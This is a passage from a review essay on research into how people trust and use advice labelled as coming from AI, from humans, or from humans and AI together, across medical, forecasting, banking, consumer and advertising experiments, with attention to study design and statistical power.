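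The labels had little effect on most ratings. The main exception was that people trusted the accurate AI answers more when they believed a doctor had written them than when they believed AI, or a doctor with AI's help, had written them. The joint label lowered trust even though it put the doctor first. But there were only about 33 people per label, and the researchers compared several ratings for three kinds of answer, so one or two differences could easily have appeared by chance. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that people also trust experts less when AI helps them.

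Labels may also influence the doctors who review AI advice. In a study by Shekar and colleagues, three physicians who knew which answers came from an AI and which came from doctors rated the AI's answers as less accurate. Six other physicians, who didn't know the source, gave the two sets of answers similar marks. With so few physicians, and different ones in each group, the difference might be due to the individual physicians rather than the labels. If the labels did cause it, some reviewers judge an AI's draft too harshly, which is the opposite of automation bias.

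### The type and timing of AI support

All these labels are brief, and readers have to imagine what the doctor does. Schaffernak and colleagues described the doctor's work in their two experiments about an eye doctor. They call AI support descriptive if it only highlights features for the doctor to interpret, and diagnostic if it also suggests what is wrong with the patient. They call its use concurrent if the doctor looks at the AI's output together with the scans and other medical information, and sequential if the doctor makes an assessment before seeing it.

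The second experiment combined both types of support with both kinds of timing and included a doctor who worked without AI. These were the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| How the doctor worked | Trust in the decision | Willingness to follow the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 5.17 | 5.54 |
| Descriptive support, concurrent | 5.51 | 5.89 |
| Descriptive support, sequential | 5.54 | 5.84 |
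| Diagnostic support, concurrent | 4.87 | 5.38 |
| Diagnostic support, sequential | 5.35 | 5.67 |

Timing hardly mattered for descriptive support, but it mattered a good deal for diagnostic support. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of one factor depends on the other. Its size is the difference between two differences:

- Concurrent use: 5.51 − 4.87 = 0.64
- Sequential use: 5.54 − 5.35 = 0.19
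- Interaction: 0.64 − 0.19 = 0.45

If type and timing worked independently, a gap this large would appear by chance less than once in a hundred experiments.

Only diagnostic support used concurrently lowered trust compared with a doctor who worked without AI. The loss of 0.30 points, about a third of a standard deviation, is close to the penalties that Reis and colleagues found for their hybrid label. When the doctor used a suggested diagnosis sequentially, trust was no lower than without AI. Descriptive support raised trust above that of the unaided doctor, although it hadn't done so reliably in the first experiment, where the averages were 5.37 and 5.28.

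Willingness to follow the advice varied less than trust did. Even the least trusted doctor did not score reliably lower on willingness than the doctor without AI. One reason may be that every vignette ended with a worrying result and a recommendation to act on it. A patient who hears that their retina is detaching will probably accept treatment, however the doctor reached the diagnosis. Schaffernak and colleagues suspect that their experiments would have shown larger differences if the doctor had told some patients that nothing was wrong. Many ratings were also near the top of the scale, which left them little room to rise.

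In the sequential vignettes, the doctor told the patient the initial assessment before looking at the AI's output. The patient therefore had direct evidence that the doctor had formed an opinion, and some participants said this was why they felt comfortable. A label can't easily provide such evidence, because a clinic can print "independently assessed by a doctor" on a report even if it isn't true.

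Of the 850 people who began the second experiment, 189 couldn't correctly identify the type of support or its timing afterwards, and the researchers excluded them. The main pattern held when the researchers included them. In the first experiment, however, the effect on uniqueness neglect was no longer reliable when the researchers included the people they had excluded. Real patients, who may be anxious and aren't tested on these details, could easily miss as much. The participants were also mostly women and young, with an average age of about 25, whereas two of the four vignettes concerned eye diseases that are more common in older people.

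### How much type and timing explain

Earlier experiments on doctors who use AI had produced conflicting results. Study 9 of Longoni and colleagues found no resistance to AI that only supported a human's decision, while Reis and colleagues found that a doctor's involvement made no difference. Schaffernak and colleagues propose that type and timing explain much of the conflict. On this view, people accept AI that informs a doctor's judgment but object to AI that might replace it.

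The experiments by Reis and colleagues fit this view well. In them, the chatbot wrote a complete answer before the doctor did anything, so the doctor had even less chance to form an independent opinion than in the concurrent diagnostic vignettes.

Other results fit less well. In *The Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Patient-Physician Trust*, Zondag, Rozestraten and colleagues (2024) asked 398 current and former patients of a Dutch hospital to judge a physician's treatment recommendation. Some read that the physician had used an AI decision aid, which predicted either a dangerous infection in a newborn or a flare-up of rheumatoid arthritis. Predicting an illness is closer to suggesting a diagnosis than to highlighting an image, so participants should have trusted that physician less. Overall, their trust was not significantly lower.

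But the experiment may have been too small to detect a penalty for using the aid. In the infection case, each group had about 90 people, and the median rating of the physician's competence was 5.6 with the aid and 5.8 without it. Women rated the physician who used the aid significantly lower for both competence and integrity. A modest penalty seems as likely as none, particularly when a life is at risk. *Patients' Perceptions Toward Human–Artificial Intelligence Interaction in Health Care* (Esmaeilzadeh, Mirzaei and Dharanikota, 2021) likewise found, among 634 people in the United States, that concerns about AI remained when it only made recommendations and a physician stayed in control.

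In an advertisement experiment that Reis and colleagues ran in 2025, ratings of family doctors did not differ significantly by whether the doctor used AI for administration, diagnosis or therapy. This is a more serious problem for the idea that the type of support explains everything, because a doctor who used AI only for administration should then have escaped the penalty.

The two sets of results are compatible if people assume the worst when they have little information. A vignette that describes a whole consultation leaves much less to guess than an advertisement does. Type and timing would then matter only when the patient learns about them. This is plausible, but neither paper tested it by comparing a brief mention of AI with a full description of the same consultation.

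Type and timing cannot explain why a chatbot with a doctor's review did no better than a chatbot alone. Schaffernak and colleagues had no AI-only condition, so their results can't show how much trust the doctor added. Their least trusted doctor averaged 4.87. That doctor would have added almost nothing if an AI alone had averaged 4.8, but a great deal if it had averaged 3.5.

A service in which doctors review a chatbot's drafts would also be hard to make sequential. The doctor would have to answer each patient's question before opening the chatbot's draft, and would then have little need for it. Schaffernak and colleagues acknowledge that sequential use may reduce the efficiency that makes hospitals want AI. A hospital could reserve sequential use for difficult or dangerous cases, but patients in the remaining cases would then have less reason for confidence.

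### When a doctor with AI beats AI alone

For *Do patients prefer a human doctor, artificial intelligence, or a blend* (2024), Riedl, Hogeterp and Reuter surveyed 1,183 people in Germany, Austria and Switzerland in 2022. They asked participants to imagine visiting a health centre with unexplained symptoms and meeting a doctor, a doctor with an AI system, or a chatbot with no doctor. On all six measures, including trust, satisfaction and willingness to follow the treatment, the doctor alone came first, the doctor with AI second and the chatbot last.

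The design probably magnified these differences. Each participant read twelve vignettes, covering all three arrangements in four branches of medicine, and almost certainly noticed that the arrangement was changing. The arrangement explained 44 percent of the variation in trust, whereas the labels used by Reis and colleagues in 2024 explained about 2 percent of the variation in reliability ratings. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the calculation by Riedl and colleagues excludes stable differences between people, but the gap is large enough to suggest that seeing all three arrangements had a strong effect.

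The human's role also differed. Riedl and colleagues had in mind a doctor who is in the room with the patient, receives a recommendation from the AI, overrules it if necessary and makes the final decision. Taking that doctor away leaves the patient with a machine, so it is unsurprising that people minded. On the platform that Reis and colleagues imagined, the patient gets a written reply in every case and never meets anyone.

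Ratings were also generally lower in psychiatry than in cardiology, orthopaedics and dermatology, and the drop was largest for the doctor with AI. Riedl and colleagues suggest that people expect a psychiatrist who consults an AI to pay less attention to the patient. If so, the AI takes away part of what the patient came for, and a label emphasising the psychiatrist's involvement would not restore it.

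Patients tend to favour hybrids more in surveys that ask them directly than in the label experiments. Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, found that 62.0 percent of 12,652 patients were positive about facilities that use AI to help with diagnosis. The figure was 79.7 percent among those who called themselves experts on AI and 46.2 percent among those with no knowledge of it. *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care*, a review, covers nine studies that compared care from a physician, from AI and from the two together. Most patients preferred the combination. In one study, 166 of 199 patients chose AI-assisted screening over screening by a physician or AI alone.

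The advertisement experiment suggests that patients may not welcome the news that a hospital's doctors use AI, even though these surveys suggest they would. As in the experiments by Palmeira and Spassova, people seem to view the combination more favourably when they can compare it with an unaided professional. Many patients may also sincerely like the idea of a combination but still feel uneasy when a particular diagnosis involves AI.

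Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, measured how much patients value a clinician's presence when AI makes the first diagnosis. Researchers at the University of Michigan and Michigan State University ran the experiment, in which AI diagnosed a rash. Each participant saw six pairs of visits and chose one visit from each pair. The visits varied at random in six respects, including the AI's performance, whether it had official approval and whether a clinician was present. This random variation lets researchers estimate how much each feature changes the chance that people choose a visit, averaged over the other features.

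People were 18.4 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if it included a clinician. About half of the visits did, so people chose roughly 59 percent of the visits with a clinician and 41 percent of those without. Approval by the US Food and Drug Administration and certification by the Mayo Clinic, a well-known American hospital, each added 11.1 points, and certification by a local hospital added 7.8. The effects on trust followed a similar pattern.

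Bracic and colleagues conclude that performance mattered most. Compared with an AI that was worse than a general practitioner, one about as good as a general practitioner gained 19.1 points, one as good as a specialist gained 24.8, and one better than a specialist gained 32.5. This ranking depends heavily on using an AI worse than a general practitioner as the starting point, and few hospitals would advertise one. If an AI already matches a general practitioner, making it better than a specialist adds 13.4 points (32.5 − 19.1), which is less than adding a clinician does.

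Because every visit involved AI, the experiment shows that people prefer AI with a clinician to AI without one, but not whether they would have preferred a clinician without AI. It also doesn't show what they thought the clinician would do. Bracic and colleagues meant the clinician to represent human oversight of the AI, but participants read only whether a clinician would be present during the visit. Some may have pictured a dermatologist examining the rash and correcting the AI, while others may have wanted someone to answer questions or just be there.

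A hospital could therefore gain the 18.4 points even if its clinicians check nothing. The researchers warn that clinicians have limited ability to oversee medical AI effectively. Nicholson Price, a co-author, told Michigan News, the University of Michigan's news service, that health systems shouldn't assume that clinicians will have the training, time or skill to do so at each visit, or that a clinician will be available at all.

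## Forecasts and estimates credited to a human and an algorithm

Unlike most patients reading a diagnosis, forecasters usually have their own estimate to compare with the advice, so judge-advisor experiments can measure how they use advice as well as what they think of its source. In a review of human and statistical prediction, Mellers, Lu and McCoy hypothesised that people might resist forecasts from humans and algorithms together less than forecasts from algorithms alone. Several teams have tested whether people make more use of the joint advice, and most have not found that they do.

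### Forecasts of world events

Himmelstein and Budescu asked people to forecast geopolitical events and offered them advice. People said they preferred a human's advice about politics and an algorithm's about economics. In the second study, which added hybrid advice as an option, people preferred the hybrid in both domains. These preferences did not affect how persuasive the advice was.

People responded to how the advice compared with their own forecast, particularly the distance between the two forecasts and the advisor's confidence relative to their own. These two features are easy to confuse. In a probability forecast, a figure near 0 or 100 percent expresses more confidence than one near 50. Suppose someone puts the chance that a government will fall this year at 60 percent, and the advisor puts it at 95. The advice is 35 points away and more confident. If the person had started at 95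 percent and the advisor had said 60, the distance would be the same, but the advisor would be less confident. Someone could reasonably revise their forecast in one case and not the other without knowing who or what had given the advice.

*Effects of Hybridization on Trust in Forecasting Advice* (Himmelstein, 2022) summarizes three studies of this kind and registers a fourth. People revised their forecasts only about half the time, although the advice would have made them more accurate on average. Under every label, the advice came from the pooled judgments of a crowd, so its quality didn't depend on whether it was labeled as hybrid.

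In the third of those studies, people acted on their preference for hybrids. When they could choose their source of advice, they chose the hybrid more often than a human or an algorithm alone, even when looking at advice reduced the bonus they could earn for accuracy.

Himmelstein therefore predicted that people would revise more often when hybrid advice was available, and would become more accurate as a result. *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025) reports two experiments relevant to this prediction. Participants again forecast geopolitical events, but saw advice only if they requested it from a source they chose. They tended to pick the hybrid when it was available, but they revised their forecasts in much the same way whichever source they picked, and having a hybrid available did not make them more accurate. Charging for advice had a clearer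 effect. People asked for it more selectively, and their accuracy improved more when they did ask.

Participants picked their own advisors, so those who received hybrid advice had presumably chosen it because they thought well of it. This makes it more surprising that they didn't give it more weight.

### Choosing an advisor and using the advice

Preference and use differ partly because people have different information at each point. People choosing an advisor have only the label to go on, while those deciding whether to revise can see two numbers, and may find the difference between 60 and 95 percent more informative than the words "human and algorithm". In *Dissociated Responses to AI*, Aydin and Malle investigated the similar idea that people assess the content of advice separately from its source. In their two survey studies, an AI's advice persuaded people as strongly as a human's.

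A hybrid is also an easy choice for anyone who is unsure whether humans or algorithms forecast better, because it doesn't require deciding between them. Choosing a hybrid for this reason is sensible, but it doesn't imply that its advice is much better than either source could have given alone.

A person can rank the hybrid first among advisors and still trust their own judgment more. The ranking compares only the advisors, while revising an estimate depends on how the advice compares with one's own judgment. The usual explanation in research on advice is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but not for the advisor's. A label such as "expert and algorithm" doesn't supply the advisor's reasons. Trust in one's own judgment may also explain why Logg and colleagues found weaker algorithm appreciation when the alternative was the participant's own estimate.

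People's stated preference for a source may still matter a great deal to a company that wants them to sign up for a forecasting service, but it is a poor guide if the company wants them to act on the forecasts.

### Higher expectations without more use

People might prefer hybrid advice because they expect it to be more accurate. Cillo, Sessa and colleagues (2026), in *The role of expectations and explicit accuracy information in the utilization*, measured both those expectations and how much people used the advice. They compared advice from human experts, algorithms and "human-in-the-loop" systems, which combine human judgment with an algorithm's output. This could mean either blended advice or an algorithm's advice reviewed by a human. They also varied whether they explicitly told participants how accurate the source was.

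Participants expected the human-in-the-loop systems to be more accurate than either the algorithms or the experts, but they didn't use the systems' advice more. This is puzzling because, among participants advised by the same type of source, those who thought it was more accurate used its advice more.

Both findings could hold. Suppose people expect a hybrid to be right 75 percent of the time and an algorithm 70 percent. Suppose also that they give advice four percentage points more weight for every ten points of extra expected accuracy, where weight is how far a person moves toward the advice, as a share of the distance between it and their initial estimate. They would then give the hybrid's advice two points more weight than the algorithm's, a difference few experiments could detect.

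It is also possible that expecting more accuracy doesn't cause people to use advice more. The correlation compares different people, and those who think well of advisors in general may both expect more accuracy and move further towards the advice. In that case, a label that slightly raised everyone's expectations might not change their estimates.

Explicit accuracy information increased participants' use of all three sources, and they used more accurate sources more, whatever their type. In earlier research, Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) pooled 346 results from 17,296 people in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*. On average, people moved 32 percent of the way towards the advice when the description of the advisor suggested low quality, 37 percent when it was neutral and 48 percent when it suggested high quality. Experience with an advisor can matter even more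 than a description. In an experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger, cited by Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022) in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, people who learned from feedback how good their advisor was gave a poor advisor an average weight of 0.26 and a good one 0.52.

Publishing accuracy figures is therefore a more dependable way for organisations to increase the use of advice than labelling it a hybrid, at least for estimates like these. A company could gain just as much by publishing the record of its algorithm alone. Cillo and colleagues conclude that organisations should show that their combination is more accurate in the setting where they use it, rather than assume that people will value it for being a combination. If the human adds no accuracy, truthful reporting will make that clear too, and customers who expected better may be disappointed.

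### An attempt to cure aversion that found none

Unlike these experiments, two preregistered studies by Darrah, Cheung and colleagues set out to create an aversion and then reduce it. Their 2026 conference abstract, *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, doesn't give sample sizes, label wordings or weights of advice.

The researchers gave participants feedback showing that the algorithm was good but not perfect, then gave them identical advice under different labels. People gave the advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from a human. Neither study found the aversion that earlier work would predict. Dietvorst and colleagues had found in 2015 that seeing an algorithm make mistakes puts people off it.

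Darrah and colleagues found that hybrid advice received no more weight than algorithmic advice under any definition of a hybrid they used. They conclude that people discount advice less if they believe an algorithm produced at least part of it.

The studies therefore can't show whether a hybrid label reduces aversion to algorithms, because participants showed none. They do suggest that mentioning a human adds nothing when people already favour the algorithm. An organisation that attributes its estimates to a human might benefit from mentioning the algorithm as well.

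The way participants could respond may explain why no aversion appeared. Dietvorst and colleagues made people choose between the model's forecasts and their own. Someone who has just watched the model make a mistake may not want to depend on it entirely. In a judge-advisor experiment, the same person can move their own estimate a third of the way towards the model's. Harvey and De Baets likewise suspected that the two methods lead researchers to different conclusions.

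People seem to have responded to hybrid advice as they did to the algorithm's in both Darrah and colleagues' study and Reis and colleagues' 2024 study of medical advice, although the two results look like opposites. Reis and colleagues' participants rated advice from a doctor and AI about the same as advice from AI alone, and lower than a doctor's. Darrah and colleagues' participants treated hybrid advice much like an algorithm's, and gave it more weight than a human's. If that is generally true, a hybrid label will be least helpful to organisations whose customers dislike the algorithm, which are the ones that most want it.

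### How large a difference the studies could have missed

How many participants an experiment needs to detect a difference between two labels depends on the size of the difference. Suppose that each participant sees only one label, and that the weight people give to advice has a standard deviation of 0.30. A study would then have an 80 percent chance of detecting the following differences:

| People per label | Difference in average weight |
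|---|---|
| 50 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.12 |
| 200 | 0.08 |
| 500 | 0.05 |

With 100 people per label, a study would usually detect a difference of about 0.11, which Bailey and colleagues found between neutral and high-quality advisors. It would usually miss one as small as 0.05, which they found between neutral and low-quality advisors. Asking each person for many estimates helps, because a person's average varies less than a single answer.

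Darrah and colleagues call their studies well powered, but power depends on the size of the effect. If they planned to detect a gap like the 15 points that Logg and colleagues found between an algorithm and other people, they could easily have missed a four- or five-point advantage for the hybrid. Such an advantage might be worthwhile for a bank that advises a million customers, though perhaps not if a banker has to spend time on every recommendation.

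Himmelstein and Budescu, Cillo and colleagues, and Darrah and colleagues all compared hybrid with algorithmic advice, and none found that people used hybrid advice more. Their agreement is more persuasive than any one of the studies. It makes a large advantage for hybrid advice unlikely for estimates of this kind, but a small one remains possible.

An average can also hide differences in how people respond to advice. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, is a meta-analysis of more than 100,000 responses from 49 judge-advisor studies. It separates whether people decline, adopt or compromise with advice from how far they move toward it. Compromise was the most common response overall, but in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised.

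If half the people who see an algorithm label revise their estimates, and they move 60 percent of the way to the advice, the average weight on the advice is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If 60 percent of people revise when they see a hybrid label, but they move only halfway, the average is also 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Comparing the averages would not show that the label changed what people did. This is less of a problem for Himmelstein and Budescu, who looked at both whether people revised and how far they moved.

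### Estimates in an experiment and decisions at a bank

Most judge-advisor experiments give participants little reason to care who is advising them. In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021), participants estimated how many people were in a photograph. The researchers then gave them advice, attributed it either to an algorithm that had learned from 5,000 images or to the average guess of 5,000 people, and told them nothing else about its source. This design isolates the effect of the label very well. But counting people is an obvious job for a computer, and nobody needs comfort or someone to hold responsible if the count is wrong, whereas patients and investors may want both when advice fails them.

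Results from lay participants may also not apply to professionals, who relied less on algorithms than lay people did in the research by Logg and colleagues. A hybrid label might help professionals more, although none of these experiments tested that.

For *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) recruited customers in two branches of a large German savings bank in autumn 2021 and showed each the details of ten real personal loans. For each loan, customers had 100 euros that they could invest or keep. They made a decision, received a recommendation and a risk rating, and decided again. At least one customer in ten would receive the actual payoff from one of their decisions.

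The researchers randomly attributed the advice to "an AI", a bank manager "who has collaborated with an AI" or simply a bank manager. They told customers who saw the second label that the manager always made the final decision, so this hybrid was an expert assisted by an AI. Customers who saw the third label received the same advice as those who saw the second, but the researchers didn't mention the AI.

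Since investing was a yes-or-no decision, Yang and colleagues counted how often the final decision matched the recommendation. The AI and the bankers working with it gave identical advice on four of the ten loans. For these, customers followed the advice 79 percent of the time under the hybrid label and 68 percent under the AI label. Across all ten loans, the hybrid label raised agreement with the advice by 15.5 percentage points, after adjustment for differences in the advice and the customers' first decisions. With only 42 customers under one label and 45 under the other, the estimate is imprecise, and the data are compatible with an increase of roughly 6 to 25 points.

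Agreement was 5.4 points lower under the hybrid label than under the label that mentioned only the manager. Yang and colleagues treat this as no difference, since it could be due to chance. But the data are compatible with a drop of up to about 13 points, so mentioning the AI may still have put some customers off.

The labels also differed in what they said about incentives. Customers who read that a manager was involved were told that the manager's commission gave the manager no incentive to mislead, while those who received the AI's advice read nothing about incentives. Some of the 15.5 points may therefore be due to this reassurance, which a bank could equally well give about its software.

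In 2024, Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment online with closely matched labels and identical advice. They told everyone that the advisor was right in about 70 percent of cases and did not mention commissions. Among the 87 German speakers they analysed, 71 percent of final decisions matched the advice under the hybrid label and 65 percent under the AI label. The adjusted difference was 7.1 points, with a plausible range of about 1 to 13. This is less than half the effect found in the bank, although the difference between the two estimates could be due to chance. The online participants were also younger, and the advisor did not come from their bank.

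Before they learned who their advisor was, the online participants said they expected, on average, 76 percent accuracy from a banker using AI, 69 percent from AI alone and 65 percent from a banker alone. As in the experiments by Cillo and colleagues, people expected the most from the combination, but these expectations did not explain how they used the advice, since adjusting for them hardly changed the effect of the label.

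Yang and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to emotional trust, meaning feeling comfortable about relying on the advisor. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. In the bank, the hybrid label raised agreement by 21 points for riskier loans and 9 points for safer ones, which fits the idea that people want a human when they are uncertain, but the difference between those two figures could easily be due to chance. In the online experiment, the hybrid label did not reliably raise emotional trust overall, though it raised it more among people who were less sure of their first decisions. Participants also reported their trust after deciding, so some who had followed the advice may have said they felt comfortable in order to justify their choice.

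The bank's customers treated the hybrid more like a human than like an algorithm, the reverse of what Darrah and colleagues found. Possible reasons are that the customers were in their own bank, were deciding about money, and knew that a banker had made the final recommendation, whereas an abstract "combination" in a forecasting experiment includes no such person. One small experiment and a smaller follow-up can't show which of these differences matters, but they are a good reason not to assume that a null result from a forecasting task applies to a bank or a clinic.

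In the first stage of the project, 27 bankers assessed loans on their own, then saw the AI's risk rating before making a final recommendation. They could earn a bonus if that recommendation was correct. Their final recommendations differed from the AI's in 30 percent of cases. Overall, they were about three points less accurate than the AI, a difference that could be due to chance.

The AI and the bankers were each right about seven of the ten loans that customers saw. The bankers corrected one of the AI's mistakes by recommending a loan of 30,000 euros to an engineer, which the AI had advised against. They made a new mistake by advising against a loan of 5,000 euros to a care worker, which the AI had recommended. Neither borrower defaulted.

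The hybrid label was not entirely accurate, because it attributed the advice to one manager. For each loan, the researchers had used the most common answer among the bankers who had assessed it with the AI, partly because the bank wanted all customers with the same label to receive the same advice. Customers could not have known how the advice was chosen, or that the banker's involvement had not made it more accurate. Yang and colleagues warn that a human's involvement could lead customers to follow even poor advice more closely.

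## Product recommendations and advertising text

Shoppers have little to go on in matters of taste except what they believe about the recommender. A prediction about a loan can be checked against whether the borrower repays it, but no later event can prove a chocolatier right about which bar a shopper will enjoy.

Companies already sell hybrid recommendations. Longoni and Cian (2020), in *When Consumers Trust AI Recommendations—or Resist Them*, describe an Amazon service in which a human stylist picks clothes from a database that AI has searched. Yang and colleagues cite the investment company Vanguard, which distinguishes its AI-based advice from a competitor's by offering clients access to human experts. Offering access to an expert promises less than having an expert review the advice, because a client who never contacts the expert may get only the software's advice.

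### Practical products and pleasures

Longoni and Cian found that people tended to prefer AI's recommendations when they cared about a product's utilitarian qualities, such as how warm a coat is, and a human's when they cared about hedonic ones, such as how nice it feels. They call this the "word-of-machine" effect. According to Boston University's *HBR piece*, they ran ten experiments with more than 3,000 people.

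In one experiment, participants chose between a property picked by a human estate agent and one picked by the agent's algorithm. UVA Darden, the business school where Cian teaches, reports that 60 percent chose the algorithm's property when thinking in practical terms, while 76 percent chose the human's when thinking about how much fun it would be to live there.

The belief can affect how food tastes. Participants in another experiment ate a piece of chocolate cake after learning that either an AI or a human chocolatier had selected its ingredients. They rated the AI's cake as healthier but less tasty, although the two cakes were identical.

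If people think AI is bad at judging pleasure, a human who is good at it might make up for the weakness. Longoni and Cian tested this with chocolate bars. Participants learned that an AI had narrowed the options and a human chocolatier had then chosen the bar to recommend. The chocolatier was an assisted expert, since the human made the final choice. For people who wanted a pleasurable chocolate, the combination did as well as a human alone.

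People accepted recommendations from a chocolatier and AI together only as readily as those from a chocolatier alone. A shop that already employs a chocolatier would therefore gain no acceptance by adding AI to the label, although the AI might save the chocolatier time. A shop that relies on AI for its recommendations could gain acceptance by adding a chocolatier.

Bowers (2022), in *When Algorithms Recommend Products, Do You Listen?*, describes the experiment differently. In this account, a computer largely devised the recipe and a chocolatier oversaw the process, which would make it a reviewed algorithm. Both accounts quote the researchers' advice that companies could let AI generate a recommendation on which a human "signs off", which is a smaller role than choosing the bar. Later accounts of study 9 on medical AI similarly reduced the doctor's role from deciding to endorsing.

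Longoni and Cian also found a limit to the preference for AI in practical matters. People who wanted a recommendation matched to their unique preferences favoured a human for both practical and pleasurable goals, which fits the idea of uniqueness neglect. A hybrid label might therefore help a tailor sell even a practical item such as a raincoat, though the chocolate experiment didn't test that.

### A laptop, a headset and a leading expert

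*The Impact of Humans vs. AI Recommendation on Consumer Reactions to Products* (Mazzù, Andria and colleagues, 2025) uses a related distinction between search products and experience products. Buyers can check the important qualities of a search product, such as a laptop's memory and screen size, before buying it. The qualities of an experience product, such as a virtual reality headset, become clear only in use. This distinction isn't quite the same as Longoni and Cian's, because an experience product needn't be pleasurable.

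The first of their three experiments had 485 participants from the United States and the United Kingdom. Each saw an online shop page that recommended one of the two products and attributed the recommendation to either AI or industry experts. For the laptop, participants thought the AI was more transparent than the experts, and this was associated with a greater intention to follow its recommendation. For the headset, the source made no clear difference.

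The second experiment, with 247 participants, replaced the ordinary experts with one who had more than 30 years of experience, official certifications and numerous awards. Participants now rated the human as more transparent and credible than the AI and had a stronger intention to follow his recommendation, though for the laptop the difference in transparency could have been due to chance.

The third experiment added a hybrid. Its 293 participants read that the recommendation came from AI, from the distinguished expert or from the two combined. They answered five questions about the source's transparency and ten about its credibility, then said how far they agreed that they would follow the recommendation. These were the average ratings, on scales from 1 to 7:

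| Product and source | Transparency | Credibility | Intention to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop, AI | about 6.0 | 5.87 | 5.90 |
| Laptop, expert | 5.90 | 5.91 | 5.35 |
| Laptop, expert with AI | 5.44 | 5.46 | 4.93 |
| Headset, AI | 5.70 | 5.47 | 5.33 |
| Headset, expert | 5.64 | 5.79 | 5.04 |
| Headset, expert with AI | 5.87 | 5.66 | 5.52 |

(The transparency rating for the AI's laptop recommendation follows from the paper's other averages.)

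For the headset, the hybrid did not differ reliably from either source on any measure. For the laptop, Mazzù and colleagues conclude that people judged the hybrid less favourably than either source alone, but this holds fully only for transparency. Participants were clearly less willing to follow the hybrid than the AI, by 0.97 points, or about 0.6 standard deviations. They were also 0.42 points less willing to follow the hybrid than the expert, but that difference could be due to chance. They rated the hybrid as reliably less credible than the expert, but not reliably less credible than the AI.

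The large gap between the hybrid and the AI also depends on an unusually high score for the AI. Averaged across both products, intention to follow the AI was 4.39 in the second experiment and 5.64 in the third, although the AI's descriptions were the same. The expert's average rose only from 5.04 to 5.19, so the AI went from well below the expert to somewhat above. The hybrid's average of 5.24 was lower than the AI's in the third experiment but well above the AI's in the second. The two experiments recruited different people, so the comparison is rough, but the third experiment alone isn't enough reason for a shop to drop its human experts.

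Mazzù and colleagues suggest that participants couldn't tell the expert's part in the hybrid recommendation from the AI's, so it seemed less transparent, which made it less credible and less worth following. The wording makes this plausible. The hybrid's description repeated the expert's biography and added a sentence saying that his insights "are associated with" AI recommendation systems, so readers couldn't tell who had chosen the laptop.

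The measurements give the explanation only limited support. Four of the five transparency questions asked whether the source would provide good information about the product, and only one asked about its working processes. Nobody asked participants whether they were confused. The proposed chain of effects is also too weak to explain most of the drop. According to the paper's estimates, one point less transparency goes with about 0.80 points less credibility, and one point less credibility with about 0.28 points less intention. The hybrid was about 0.6 points less transparent than the AI, so the chain accounts for

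0.6 × 0.80 × 0.28 ≈ 0.13 points

of the 0.97-point difference in intention. Most of the difference must have come about in some other way.

Each type of product also had only one example. In a pretest, 46 of 80 people classed a laptop as a search product, so many shoppers may not think of laptops that way.

Mazzù and colleagues review several other consumer experiments, most of them with results more favourable to hybrids. Jin and Zhang found that people thought AI less competent than a human at recommending experiences, but not when it assisted a human expert. Peng, Luo and Guo found that in second-hand sales, a seller together with AI seemed more objective than a seller alone and buyers would pay more, but the combination did no better than AI alone. By contrast, Bian and colleagues found that disaster warnings from experts and AI together were less effective than warnings from either alone.

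The successful combinations for experiences and for chocolate gave the AI a clear supporting role, whereas the laptop label did not. This fits the idea that people want to know who did what, but the experiments also differed in their products and in how expert the human was, so role clarity is only one possible explanation. A direct test would keep the laptop and the expert and change only the last sentence, telling some participants that the expert chose from a shortlist produced by the AI.

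### Advertising text by one author or two

Advertising text isn't advice in the usual sense, since its purpose is to sell something, and a reader can like an advertisement without intending to buy the product. But researchers can have a human and an algorithm actually write the text together, and then measure the effect of the label separately from the quality of the text, which is rarely possible with recommendations.

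In *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*, Zhang and Gosline (2023) asked ten professional writers at a leading consulting firm to write texts of under 100 words. The texts were advertisements for five products, including an air fryer and an electric bike, and messages for five campaigns to change people's behaviour, such as one for recycling. Each writer wrote one text alone and another after seeing ChatGPT-4's version, which they could edit or use as inspiration. ChatGPT-4 also wrote each text twice, once alone and once after seeing a professional's version.

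This produced two kinds of hybrid, one in which the human made the final decisions and one in which the AI did. The first is an assisted expert, a writer who was given ChatGPT-4's draft. The second reverses the roles in a reviewed algorithm, since the human wrote the draft and the AI decided what to keep, without a human checking the result.

The researchers then recruited 1,203 people online to rate the texts. Each person read ten texts, all produced by the same method. A third of the participants saw no mention of humans or AI. Another third read about the four methods but didn't know which one had produced their texts. The rest knew the method. The four methods and three levels of information made twelve groups of about 100 people each.

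Participants imagined they were selling the product. They rated their satisfaction with the text from 1 to 7 and said how much of a $1,000 budget they would pay to use it. They also rated their interest in the product or how much the campaign message had convinced them.

| Who produced the text | Satisfaction when blind | Change when informed | Change in amount offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional alone | 4.93 | +0.09 | +20% |
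| ChatGPT-4 alone | 5.29 | −0.05 | −1% |
| Professional, after seeing ChatGPT-4's text | 4.95 | 0.00 | +11% |
| ChatGPT-4, after seeing a professional's text | 5.23 | +0.08 | +13% |

(The percentages are conversions of the paper's estimates, which use the logarithm of the amount.)

Readers who didn't know how the texts were produced preferred those whose final version ChatGPT-4 wrote. Professionals who had seen ChatGPT-4's text did no better than those who hadn't. The text they started from scored 5.29 unedited, and on average readers liked it less after the professionals changed it. The gap between the two hybrids was smaller for products than for campaigns. Zhang and Gosline think this is because the professionals kept more of the AI's wording when a text mostly listed a product's features.

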